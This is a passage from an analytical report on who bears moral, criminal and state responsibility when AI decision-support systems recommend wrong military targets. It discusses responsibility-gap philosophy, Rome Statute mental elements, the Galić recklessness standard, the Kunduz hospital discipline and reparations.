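American families have received somewhat more information. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six US Army reservists at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports that a brigadier general briefed at least three of the bereaved families on the Army's investigation in mid-November. The Army has not published that report either, and several relatives complained about a lack of accountability, but they could question an officer for hours. Briefing families in a country the US has been at war with is much harder, though an unclassified summary would reach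 them without a meeting.

Congress may force the Pentagon to release its findings, at least to lawmakers. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report on Minab within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to compel its release. The Pentagon could delay the House deadline by maintaining that the investigation is ongoing, which a fixed date would prevent.

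## Whether anyone is morally responsible when the recommendation was wrong

After the Minab strike, officials blamed staff who had expected too much of Maven, and Palantir pointed to the data. Whether any of them deserves moral blame depends on the conditions for blame, of which philosophers usually set three.

- The person contributed to the harm, either by doing something or by failing to do something she should have done.
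- She had enough control. She could have acted differently, and this could have changed the outcome.
- She knew what she was doing and what might follow, or her ignorance was culpable, meaning that it was her own fault. An officer who doesn't know that a building is a school because she never opened the photograph in the file is culpably ignorant. An officer whose file held only a convincing forgery is not.

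Control and knowledge come in degrees, so blame does too.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. With an ordinary product, the user is responsible for harm if the product works as its instructions describe, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. If a candle in normal use burns down a house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning in use disrupts this division of responsibility. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while it was running.

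Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to autonomous weapons. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, without any malfunction. Together, the two papers make roughly this argument:

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither its makers nor its users can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
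3. They therefore don't deserve blame for the harm it does in that case.
4. The machine doesn't deserve blame either, because blame goes with punishment and a machine cannot suffer.
5. It is wrong to fight a war by means that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias stops at the third step. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines and has to find new rules for the gap. Sparrow goes further and considers who might take the blame for the bombing. If the programmers warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, whoever deployed it anyway took on that risk. The commander then resembles a gunner who knows that some shells land off target. But Sparrow argues that the more independently the aircraft chooses its targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for those choices. He compares such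 weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear the blame.

Sparrow bases the fifth step on respect for the dead. He thinks an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that make this the usual result.

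### What changes when a person approves the strike

Sparrow concedes that requiring human approval for every use of force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. But he thinks a version of it returns when the person relies crucially on what a machine has already decided. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for firing. An officer who receives only a name and a score is in much the same position, because she controls whether the strike happens but has little control over whether it hits the right person.

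Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Matthias overlooks this in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, where he writes that nobody would need the machine if an expert could verify each diagnosis. An analyst might need weeks to search thousands of images for a missile launcher, but only a minute to look at the one the software found. The army saves time and she keeps real control. With a score based on phone records, however, finding out whether the man is a fighter may take as long as investigating him from scratch. The army then has to give up much of the speed or much of the reviewer's control. The gap argument is strongest in such cases because the software's output is hard to check, which has little to do with whether the software learns.

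The claim that nobody can predict the machine is weaker. Matthias says that a statistical error rate doesn't help settle responsibility, since it can't rule out an error in a given case. But a drunk driver can't predict which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, and he still deserves blame for driving. Blame for taking a risk requires knowing about the risk, but it doesn't require knowing who will be harmed. A commander who knows that one in ten names on a list is wrong therefore knows enough to be responsible for using it, even if she doesn't know which names are wrong.

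Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers supports his argument less than he thinks. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that adults who arm children are plainly responsible for the killings that follow. They give the example of Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it, just as it is negligent to give a learner driver the car keys and stay at home. On this view, a system's unpredictability is a reason to blame whoever deployed it. Wood and Rebera would also reject the comparison, but because they hold that machines only execute processes and don't decide or choose anything.

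Two of Sparrow's premises still hold when a human approves the recommendation. The software can't take the blame, though this matters less when a person might. And the relatives of a man killed because of a bad recommendation have the same claim to an answer as the relatives of a man killed by an autonomous weapon. Whether decision support fails Sparrow's test therefore depends on whether an army can usually identify someone who knowingly accepted the risk. It often can, because somebody chose the software, set the threshold and decided how long a review should take. Drinkall makes a similar point about language models. The three he tested differed so much in how often they struck civilian targets that picking one for military use amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

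### Nobody to blame, many to blame, or the wrong person

People use "responsibility gap" loosely for three situations that need different responses.

In a true responsibility gap, which Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void, nobody meets the conditions for blame. This could happen if a careful army had tested its software and its staff had checked a target against two good sources, but both sources were wrong for unrelated reasons that no one could have discovered. Blaming someone anyway would be unjust. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for what autonomous machines do, which they call a "blank check". This would give the victims' relatives someone to question, and it might make that person more careful about what she signs. But accepting the consequences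 of a mistake doesn't make it her fault.

Often, though, many people have each contributed a little to a wrong strike. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this the problem of many hands. The paper is about government, but the problem fits a targeting staff well. Suppose four people check each nomination, and each independently catches half of the wrong ones. About 6% of the wrong nominations get past all four. If each person becomes slightly less careful and catches only 40%, about 13% get through, which roughly doubles the number of wrong strikes.

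Thompson judges each person by what they caused and willed, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. According to a review of his later book, *Restoring Responsibility*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he assigns most of the responsibility to the people who design an institution, and some to junior officials, depending on what an average official could have achieved in the circumstances. In the example, each of the four checkers deserves a little blame, and a manager who saw the rate of caught errors falling and did nothing deserves considerably more. An inquiry that finds a dozen small faults and concludes that nobody was responsible has mistaken responsibility shared among many people for an absence of responsibility.

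People may also misattribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system, as Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. According to EPIC, an ethnography organisation that hosted a session on her work, this can happen by accident or by intention. *This morning's Observer column* applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to Air France pilots and to the safety driver in an Uber test car that was driving itself when its sensing system failed and it ran over a pedestrian.

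An Army board recommended reprimanding an officer after a Patriot missile hit an American F-18, although he had not expected his order to launch anything. This looks like a military example of a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. An analyst who approves a recommended strike can be exposed in the same way, because her name is on the file, while the people who set the threshold and the quota may not appear in it. But an analyst who had the time, evidence and authority to stop a bad strike and didn't bother to look is rightly blamed.

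### Four ways for responsibility to fail

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes gaps in culpability (blame), moral accountability (explanation), public accountability (answering to the public) and active responsibility (the duty to prevent future harm). Any one of these gaps can occur without the others.

| Form of responsibility | What it requires | How it could fail by itself |
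|---|---|---|
| Blame | Someone did wrong, with enough knowledge and control | Everyone was careful and can explain what they did, but a coincidence defeated every check |
| Explanation | People can give each other the reasons for what they did | An officer knowingly took a bad risk and deserves blame, but cannot say why the software chose this man |
| Public answerability | Officials explain themselves to a public body that can question and judge them | Investigators know who made the mistake and why, but the government keeps their report secret |
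| Forward-looking duty | People recognise their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | A software team considers civilian safety someone else's job, although nothing has gone wrong yet |

The causes differ as well. An opaque model makes explanation harder. Public answerability weakens when a government hands work to private companies that don't want to disclose how their products function. People can fail to meet the forward-looking duty even when they know what it is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe soldiers who understand that they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or the capacity to resist pressure from their superiors.

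Fixing one gap may therefore leave the others open. Software that explained its scores perfectly would help an officer explain her decision, but it wouldn't show who should have corrected a false record. Blame doesn't always require an explanation of the software's output, either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that a commander with enough knowledge and training who consciously deploys an unpredictable system is culpable if it unlawfully kills innocent civilians, because she could and should have known better.

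They also explain that gaps in blame matter because people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Citing the philosopher John Danaher, they add that frustration at finding nobody to blame may strengthen the desire for a scapegoat. If so, true gaps make moral crumple zones more likely.

### How much risk is acceptable

A commander who uses a system knowing its error rate is responsible for its errors, in the sense that she chose to accept them. That alone does not show that she did anything wrong. Surgeons accept known risks every day, and armies have always attacked on intelligence that was sometimes false. Matthias himself describes a loss that is nobody's fault and involves no learning machine. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, the radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, and the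 vehicle falls into a hole.

Simpson and Müller offer the most developed account of when such a risk is justified. They start with the example of a bridge that collapses. Someone is to blame if the builder put too much sand in the concrete, or if someone drove a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons. But nobody is to blame if the bridge met a reasonable standard and fell in a once-in-300-years flood, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could have done more good elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level.

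They then argue that a weapon, too, may sometimes kill the wrong person without anyone being to blame. Their example is an autonomous weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 fighters. They require that civilians face less risk from a force that uses the weapon than from an all-human force, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. Governments would have to test and license the weapon, and would share the blame if they neglected to do so.

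Simpson and Müller's account suits decision support well because the errors these systems make are often like a drug's side effects. One patient hallucinating after taking a malaria pill doesn't show that the pill is worse than it should be, just as one wrong name doesn't show that a target list is. To find out, someone has to count how often such errors occur. Simpson and Müller add that the drug's maker may owe the patient compensation even if it did nothing wrong.

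Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet agreed what counts as reasonable care with AI, so telling people to meet a reasonable standard restates the problem. They also worry that "as low as technologically feasible" leaves the decision to engineers. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on what doctors consider acceptable. The objection shows that the standard needs public debate, but it doesn't show that a standard is impossible.

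The two conditions are harder to meet than they look. The first concerns a civilian's total risk, which depends on both the number of strikes and how likely each is to go wrong. An army whose software makes each strike safer can therefore still fail this condition if it strikes much more often.

The risk may also move from some civilians to others. Simpson and Müller discuss a population of 20 million in which everyone has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some hazard, so the expected number of deaths is 40. One policy halves the risk for everyone, which reduces expected deaths to 20. Another reduces it to almost nothing for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but Simpson and Müller find this policy objectionable unless there is some other reason for it, because it makes some people worse off for the benefit of others. Software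 that scores people as suspected fighters could likewise reduce civilian deaths overall while putting ambulance drivers, police officers and families who move often in more danger than before. An average error rate would not show this, so to claim that the risk was justified, an army would need to know the rate for the groups its software is most likely to confuse with fighters.

### One wrong approval, with the facts changed

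In an invented case, software gives a man a high score as a suspected member of a rocket crew. The written rules require an analyst to confirm his address, check that he is an adult and find one informant who names him. She does all of this, finds nothing odd and approves his nomination as a target. Her commander orders the strike, which kills the man. He was a taxi driver who had taken over his cousin's phone a week earlier. The cousin had the same name, and the informant had meant the cousin. The army's system held a recorded call in which the taxi driver explained that the number was now his. The rules didn't require anyone to play it, and finding and translating it would have taken 20 minutes.

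The analyst had ten minutes because the army had good reason to expect a rocket attack on a town that evening. An independent test the month before had found that 2% of approved names were wrong, and the army knew of no feasible way to lower that rate in the time available. The analyst could refuse any name without penalty.

On these facts she is not to blame. She helped to cause the death and could have prevented it, but she didn't know about the cousin, and her ignorance was not her fault. The commander accepted a known risk in order to protect a town. If the strike was also proportionate and exposed civilians to no more danger than the alternatives, the death is a tragic accident of a kind that happened long before AI, and nobody is to blame, though the family would still be owed an explanation.

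But following the rules isn't enough to make her innocent. If the first page of the file had shown that the man was at his taxi rank when the informant placed him at a rocket launch, she would have had a duty to stop, whatever the checklist required.

Suppose the analyst had an hour and no other work, which was enough time to find the recording. If her unit knew that phones often changed hands, a conscientious analyst would probably have looked for it, and she deserves some blame for treating the written minimum as enough. Whoever wrote the rules also deserves some blame for leaving out a check against a familiar error.

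Now suppose she again had only ten minutes, but no rockets were expected and the commander simply wanted 60 approvals from each ten-hour shift. Her responsibility hardly changes, since she still had no chance to hear the recording, but the commander is much more to blame because he made the necessary check impossible for the sake of output. If an inquiry stopped at the analyst's signature, she would be in a moral crumple zone.

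**Known error rate.** Suppose the rockets and the ten minutes are restored, but the test had found that 20% of approved names were wrong, and the commander and the analyst had both read the result. If the unit approves 500 names a month, that is 100 wrong names instead of 10. The commander can't excuse the taxi driver's death as unforeseeable, because he knew that some of the targets would not be fighters, even if he didn't know which ones. He would have to show that every alternative was worse, which is difficult when one target in five is not a fighter. Whether he also had criminal intent is a separate question. The analyst can no longer defend herself by saying she followed the rules, because she knew how often they failed and should at least have objected.

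If the commander had kept the test result from her, she would have a good excuse and he would deserve more blame. If nobody had run a test, he would be to blame for his ignorance unless testing was impractical. Lavender suggests that testing is rarely impractical, since staff reportedly checked several hundred names for it within about two weeks of the start of a war.

**Right to refuse.** Suppose the error rate is 2% again, but standing orders oblige the analyst to approve any name that passes the three checks. These orders make no difference to her blame for this death. She had no doubts and would have approved the name anyway, so the orders don't explain what she did.

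Once a reviewer doubts a recommendation, how much she is to blame for approving it depends on whether she was free to refuse. If she recognised the target's address as a taxi office, suspected a mistake and was free to refuse, she would be more to blame than anyone else involved if she approved the name. If standing orders leave her little freedom to refuse, the officer who wrote them has largely made that decision for her. She could still tell the commander what she suspects, and she would be at fault if she kept quiet. If she told him and he ordered the strike without looking into it, most of the blame would be his.

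## When individuals can be prosecuted

A commander who orders a strike without looking into an analyst's doubts may deserve most of the blame without being guilty of a war crime. To convict him, a prosecutor must prove both that he committed a prohibited act and that he did so with a particular state of mind, known as the mental element. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, reported that no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting. We can therefore only partly predict how judges would treat such a case, though the legal definitions of the crimes already rule out many outcomes.

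### The crimes and their mental elements

The main modern list of war crimes is in the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). Additional Protocol I has an older list of "grave breaches", which its member states must prosecute.

| Crime | Prohibited act | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians (Rome Statute, Article 8) | Directing an attack against civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting | The accused meant to attack them and knew they were civilians |
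| Causing clearly excessive harm (Rome Statute, Article 8) | Launching an attack | The accused knew it would cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated |
| Indiscriminate attack (Additional Protocol I, Article 85) | Launching an attack that strikes military targets and civilians without distinction, and so causing death or serious injury | The accused acted wilfully and knew the attack would cause excessive civilian harm |

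Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that the Rome Statute's version of the first crime punishes the conduct of directing the attack, even if nobody dies, while the Protocol's version requires death or serious injury. The difference matters for a reviewer who fails to stop a strike, because criminal liability for failing to act seems to be limited to crimes that require a result. Bo expects such failures of oversight to become the main way people contribute to unlawful strikes. The Rome Statute also has separate crimes of attacking civilian objects and attacking schools or hospitals. Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on proving international crimes, suggests that recklessness may not be enough for the latter.

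Under the Rome Statute, the crime of causing excessive harm is narrower than the rule on proportionality. The harm must be "clearly" excessive, and judges weigh it against the "overall" advantage. An attack can therefore break the rule without being a crime. The Statute also has no such crime for internal conflicts.

This may nevertheless be the crime that decision support makes easier to prove. If the software forecast 100 civilian deaths and the commander read the forecast, the file records what he knew. A forecast of a one-in-four chance of 40 deaths is less useful to a prosecutor, since it shows only that the commander knew the strike might kill 40 people. If the software forecast five deaths and 40 people died, the forecast helps his defence, unless he knew it was worthless.

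The UN mission's finding on Minab concerned an indiscriminate attack. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so an ICC prosecutor would have to fit the facts into one of its other crimes. Under Additional Protocol I, the grave breach of launching an indiscriminate attack does not require the attacker to aim at civilians. It concerns attacks that affect them incidentally, according to the ICRC's commentary, which Case Matrix Network reproduces. The ICRC's catalogue of customary law also lists an indiscriminate attack that kills or injures civilians as a war crime, which matters for states outside the Protocol, but national criminal codes differ in how much of this they adopt.

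### Why an approved machine error usually falls short

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists, or that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If software labels a milk tanker as a missile launcher, and both the analyst and the commander believe the label, they intend to destroy the vehicle but don't know it is civilian. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is an excuse if it removes the mental element, as this one does.

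Under Article 32, a mistake does not have to be reasonable to count as an excuse, so an analyst who believed the label because she was lazy has the same excuse as one who checked carefully. But judges do not have to accept an analyst's account of what she believed, because the court's *Elements of Crimes*, a companion text to the Statute, lets them infer knowledge from the circumstances. If the video showed the driver unloading milk for ten minutes and she watched all of it, they would probably not accept that she believed she was seeing a launcher.

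*Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes the responsibility gap in legal terms: when a human relies on an algorithm, no human has the mental element the crime requires. This is true of people who believe the output, but an officer who approves a name he knows is wrong has the full mental element, and the software's recommendation does not excuse him.

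Mistakes about the law are harder to classify. An analyst can't escape conviction by saying she didn't know attacking civilians was a crime, but Article 32 may excuse a legal mistake that removes the mental element. Heller, in *Mistake of Legal Element, the Common Law, and Article 32*, argues that the drafters meant this exception to cover mistakes about the definition of a legal element of the crime. Suppose she knows that a man is a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry and wrongly thinks this makes him a fighter. She has all the facts, but on Heller's reading she does not know that he is a civilian. If judges accepted this, an army's loose definition of membership could protect everyone who applied it in good faith. Prosecutors could then pursue only people who knew the definition was wrong.

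A commander who approves a long list of targets can be almost certain that at least one is wrong, but this would probably not be enough to convict him. If one name in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, a list of 50 names has a 99.5% chance of including at least one wrong one. A prosecutor could argue that the commander who approved it knew his orders would, in the ordinary course of events, lead to an attack on a civilian. But the same reasoning would make nearly every commander in a long war a criminal, because even with an error rate of only 1%, an army that strikes 500 targets is almost as certain to hit a wrong one. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. They would probably consider each attack separately, and in each one the commander believed he was attacking a fighter.

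### The recklessness standard

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) accepted a lower standard in 2003, when it judged Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general accused of a campaign of shelling and sniping against civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The Protocol makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully". The judges held that this covers someone who is reckless, accepting that something may happen without being certain that it will, but not someone who is merely negligent and doesn't have the consequences in mind at all.

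The judgement is less clear about how much the accused must know. It requires that he "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, but the second half of that phrase sounds like the negligence the judges had just excluded. The tribunal's own summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), leaves those words out. In doubtful cases, both texts require the prosecution to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant.

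For disproportionate attacks, the ICTY required proof that the accused knew of circumstances in which excessive casualties were to be expected. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes* also require proof that the accused himself judged whether the casualties would be excessive. A commander who read a forecast of 100 deaths and never considered whether that was excessive would therefore have a better defence at the ICC than at the ICTY.

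If a commander knows from a test that only 36% of the people on a list are fighters, and he orders strikes on all of them without any other evidence, he is very likely acting recklessly. He has accepted that most of his targets will be civilians, and no reasonable person could believe on that evidence that any particular target was a fighter.

A list that is 90% correct is a harder case, because believing that a person on it is a fighter may be reasonable. Much would depend on what else the commander knew, for example that most of the errors came from phones that had changed hands and that a ten-minute check would catch many of them. If he then cancelled the check to get more targets when no attack was imminent, a court could well call that reckless. If rockets were about to hit a town and no useful check was feasible, he would have a good answer to that charge. The error rate alone does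 little to settle the question, and Bo finds no agreement among states even on whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate.

A recklessness standard, which requires a person to knowingly accept a risk, would still not cover many reviewers. The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an earlier article in which Bo found that even lower forms of intent might not be met in most cases of human-machine teaming. One reason is that the machine changes what people perceive. An analyst who sees two sources on a well-organised screen may not realise that both repeat the same intercepted call, and so may not notice the risk she is taking.

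The Sarajevo case is also only a distant precedent for prosecuting someone who acts on a system's wrong recommendation. The judges convicted Galić of terrorising civilians, which requires a specific purpose, and then dismissed the separate counts of attacking civilians. They did not have to decide whether a person is guilty if he sincerely aims at fighters but uses a method he knows to be unreliable. The ICC would be even less likely to convict such a person. Bo cites one of its early decisions for the view that these crimes require direct intent.

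### Command responsibility needs someone else's crime

A superior can also be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. To convict a military commander under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because he failed to control them properly, that he knew or should have known about the crime, and that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or report it to the authorities.

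The "should have known" standard covers a careless commander, but only if his carelessness concerns a crime by someone else. If the analyst sincerely believed that the tanker was a launcher, she committed no crime, so Article 28 does not apply to her commander, however badly he ran the unit. The software cannot take her place as the perpetrator. A post on the blog Rethinking SLIC warns that, with autonomous weapons, if the "primary perpetrator" is a robot without a guilty mind, there may be no crime for its superior to answer for. Decision support does involve a human subordinate, but she has usually committed no crime either.

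Prosecutors can use Article 28 against a superior when a subordinate is guilty. For example, analysts might meet a quota by approving targets they know are civilians, while their commander ignores complaints about it. The Statute's standard is more lenient for civilian superiors, such as ministry officials, who are liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

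Under Article 25, a person can commit a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. A prosecutor can therefore directly charge a commander who knows that a house holds only civilians and puts it in the queue for an unsuspecting analyst to approve.

### The analyst, the lawyer, the commander and the developer

A prosecutor would have to prove that the analyst knew the target was civilian or, under the recklessness standard, that she realised it might well be. The best evidence would be the system's log of which documents she opened and how long she spent on them, and any messages in which she expressed doubt. If the log shows that she spent 20 seconds on the review and opened no documents, it is evidence of a poor review, but it also supports her claim that she did not know the target was civilian. Orders would not excuse her if she knew they were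 unlawful or if they were manifestly unlawful.

Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) warns that operators will be legally responsible for outcomes they could not realistically predict or prevent. In a war crimes trial, the mental element should largely protect them from this. The danger is greater in disciplinary proceedings, where negligence can be enough.

A legal adviser doesn't launch the attack, so the likely charge is assisting a crime. Article 25 requires that she gave her help "for the purpose of facilitating" it, so honest but bad advice is not enough. The prosecutor would look at her drafts, the intelligence she received and her messages to the commander. If her first draft called the building a school and the final version called it a barracks, the prosecutor would want to know why. If a language model wrote the final opinion, the wording would be weaker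 evidence of her state of mind.

The commander who set the threshold is probably the most likely defendant of the four, because he made a general decision and may have seen its measured results. But setting a threshold isn't the same as launching an attack, and Bo notes that it is unclear whose act counts as the attack when AI is involved. The prosecutor would have to connect his decision to particular strikes and show what he knew about the people it added to the list. She would want the dated test reports, a record of every change to the threshold, minutes of meetings and any warnings from staff. She could use a sample check like the one reported for Lavender to show that a commander who read it knew one name in ten was wrong. His lawyer could use the same check to show that he had reason to believe each man was a fighter, which would be the better argument under Article 30.

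The developer is the hardest to prosecute, since she may have finished her work years before the strike. In Bo's view, causation will depend on what the developer could foresee, and an opaque model may make this impossible to test. A developer who only knew that her product made mistakes did not supply it "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. Article 25 also covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. An engineer who lowers the threshold for a unit that she knows is planning to attack civilians could be guilty under this provision. Test results, support requests and messages between her and the unit would be the main evidence.

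The relevant knowledge may also be divided among several people, as it may have been at Minab. To establish one person's guilt, a prosecutor cannot combine what an analyst knew about a site with the act of an officer who approved the strike without that knowledge. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone in a targeting process can believe that someone else caused a mistake. The officer who estimates the casualties feels pressure from the commander, the commander relies on the estimate, and both can point to flaws in the intelligence. Some may be deceiving themselves, but each may also be telling the truth about what they knew.

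### Military discipline and the Kunduz hospital

Military law can punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. In American military law, a killing through culpable negligence can be manslaughter. Dereliction of duty includes neglecting a duty that the service member knew or should have known about, and a prosecutor who charges it has to identify that duty. If a written rule requires an analyst to compare the target with a recent picture and she didn't, the case is fairly simple. If the procedure only requires her to "review" the system's recommendation, her lawyer can argue that she did. Commanders can also issue a reprimand or impose another administrative penalty without a criminal trial.

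They chose this course after an American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, killing 42 people. AI had no reported part in the strike. According to The Hill, the intended target was an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres away. *USA: Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime* reports that the military had already identified the hospital as a "no-strike" target. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, blamed human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures.

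The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reported that one officer was suspended from command and ordered out of Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two had to retrain. Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016), which appeared a day later, reported that five people were ordered out of the country. Nobody faced a court-martial, although CBS News' *U.S. decides on punishment for deadly hospital attack* notes that such penalties can effectively end a military career. Doctors Without Borders had called for criminal proceedings.

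Votel said that because the strike was unintentional, it was "out of the realm of a war crime", according to The Washington Times (2016). This fairly summarises the position under Article 30, since the investigation found that the personnel did not know they were attacking a hospital. His conclusion would be premature under the ICTY's standard, because a court would also have to ask whether anyone realised that the building might be protected and attacked anyway.

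Judging by Kunduz, if American staff approved a wrong recommendation in good faith, several people would receive modest penalties and no judge would examine the case in public. But U.S. Central Command released the Kunduz investigation within seven months, so the families and the public at least received an official account. The Pentagon had still not published its Minab report after nine months.

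### Which court could hear a case

The ICC can try individuals but not states or companies. It generally has jurisdiction only if the crime took place on the territory of a member state or the accused is a national of one. A non-member can accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, and the UN Security Council can refer a situation involving any country.

Neither the United States nor Iran had joined the International Criminal Court when their war began. Iran could make a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, which could allow a case over Minab but also expose Iran's own officials to prosecution. A Security Council referral is unlikely, since the United States has a veto. Israel is not a member either, but the court treats Palestine as one and therefore claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza. Israel disputes that jurisdiction.

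Afghanistan was a member in 2015, so the court could in principle have considered Kunduz. But under Article 17 it must reject a case that a state with jurisdiction has investigated and decided not to prosecute, unless that state was unwilling or unable to act genuinely. Signs of unwillingness include proceedings meant to shield the accused, unjustified delay and a lack of independence. A case must also be grave enough, and under Article 8 the court focuses particularly on crimes that form part of a plan, a policy or a large-scale pattern. A policy of attacking thousands of people from a list known to be unreliable would therefore be a stronger candidate than one mistaken strike, which might not qualify.

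National courts outside the attacking state can sometimes try foreigners for war crimes. But they would first have to arrest the accused, and the army that holds the logs and test reports would probably refuse to hand them over.

### Whether recklessness should be a crime

Heller, whose article on autonomous weapons Bo is answering, thinks honest mistakes should remain outside the criminal law. A soldier who attacks a vehicle he honestly mistakes for an enemy tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller considers an accountability gap created by machines a concern only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers, and he expects better target recognition to make it smaller. His reasoning also applies to decision support. Officers must act on incomplete information, and fear of prison could deter them from lawful attacks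 that would protect their own civilians.

Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable, since it exists partly because criminal law concentrates on intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to act on unintended harm. She suspects that people often use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole system. She also doubts Heller's comparison, since nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors, and human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate. She expects the mental element for these crimes to shift towards knowledge of risk, with courts asking whether the harm was foreseeable.

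The two positions are closer than they seem, because recklessness as the ICTY defined it does not cover an honest mistake by someone unaware of the risk. They conflict over a commander who honestly believes that each target is probably genuine but knows that his procedure is bad. Bo has the stronger case. If the commander has read the test result and cancels a feasible check to get more targets, the civilian deaths that follow result from a risk he chose to impose. An offence limited to serious, known and avoidable risks would cover him but not an officer who made a reasonable decision under pressure.

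On its own, such an offence would discourage testing, because a commander who never ordered a test would have no known error rate and could use ignorance as a defence. Military law would therefore also need to require testing and punish failure to test as dereliction.

If the offence covered only people who approve strikes, it would mostly apply to analysts, who could be blamed for failures they had little control over. To reach the people with more control, it would also have to cover setting the threshold or the time allowed for review, and cancelling the checks.

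## What states and software companies answer for

A state can owe reparation for a wrong strike even if no officer involved committed a crime. The main statement of the rules is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. Under the articles, a state is responsible when an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

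### Attribution and breach

Attribution is rarely in doubt after a military strike, because whatever a state's armed forces do in that capacity is the state's own act, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. If an air force bombs a bakery because a program labelled it a weapons workshop, the bombing is the state's act, and the state cannot attribute it to the program or the company that sold it. A company engineer who adjusts the program on the military's instructions may also be acting for the state. Claimants seldom need to prove this, because the armed forces carried out the strike, which is enough to attribute it to the state.

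A state that knowingly helps another break the law can also be responsible. For example, a government might give an ally a target list knowing that the ally attacks everyone on it without checking the targets. Lawyers disagree about how much the first government must know or intend to be responsible.

An army that could have checked a target and didn't has breached the duty of precautions, whatever its officers believed and even if none of them had criminal intent. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal the two governments set up after their war, applied this rule in 2004 to an Eritrean air raid in which aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. The commission was not convinced that Eritrea had aimed at civilians, and thought the aircraft's computers might have held inaccurate target data. It still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all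 feasible precautions, and did not have to decide which programmer or pilot had made the mistake.

### Whether a reasonable mistake excuses the state

The case is harder when staff make every feasible check and the building still turns out to be a school. Lawyers disagree about whether the state has broken the rule against attacking civilians.

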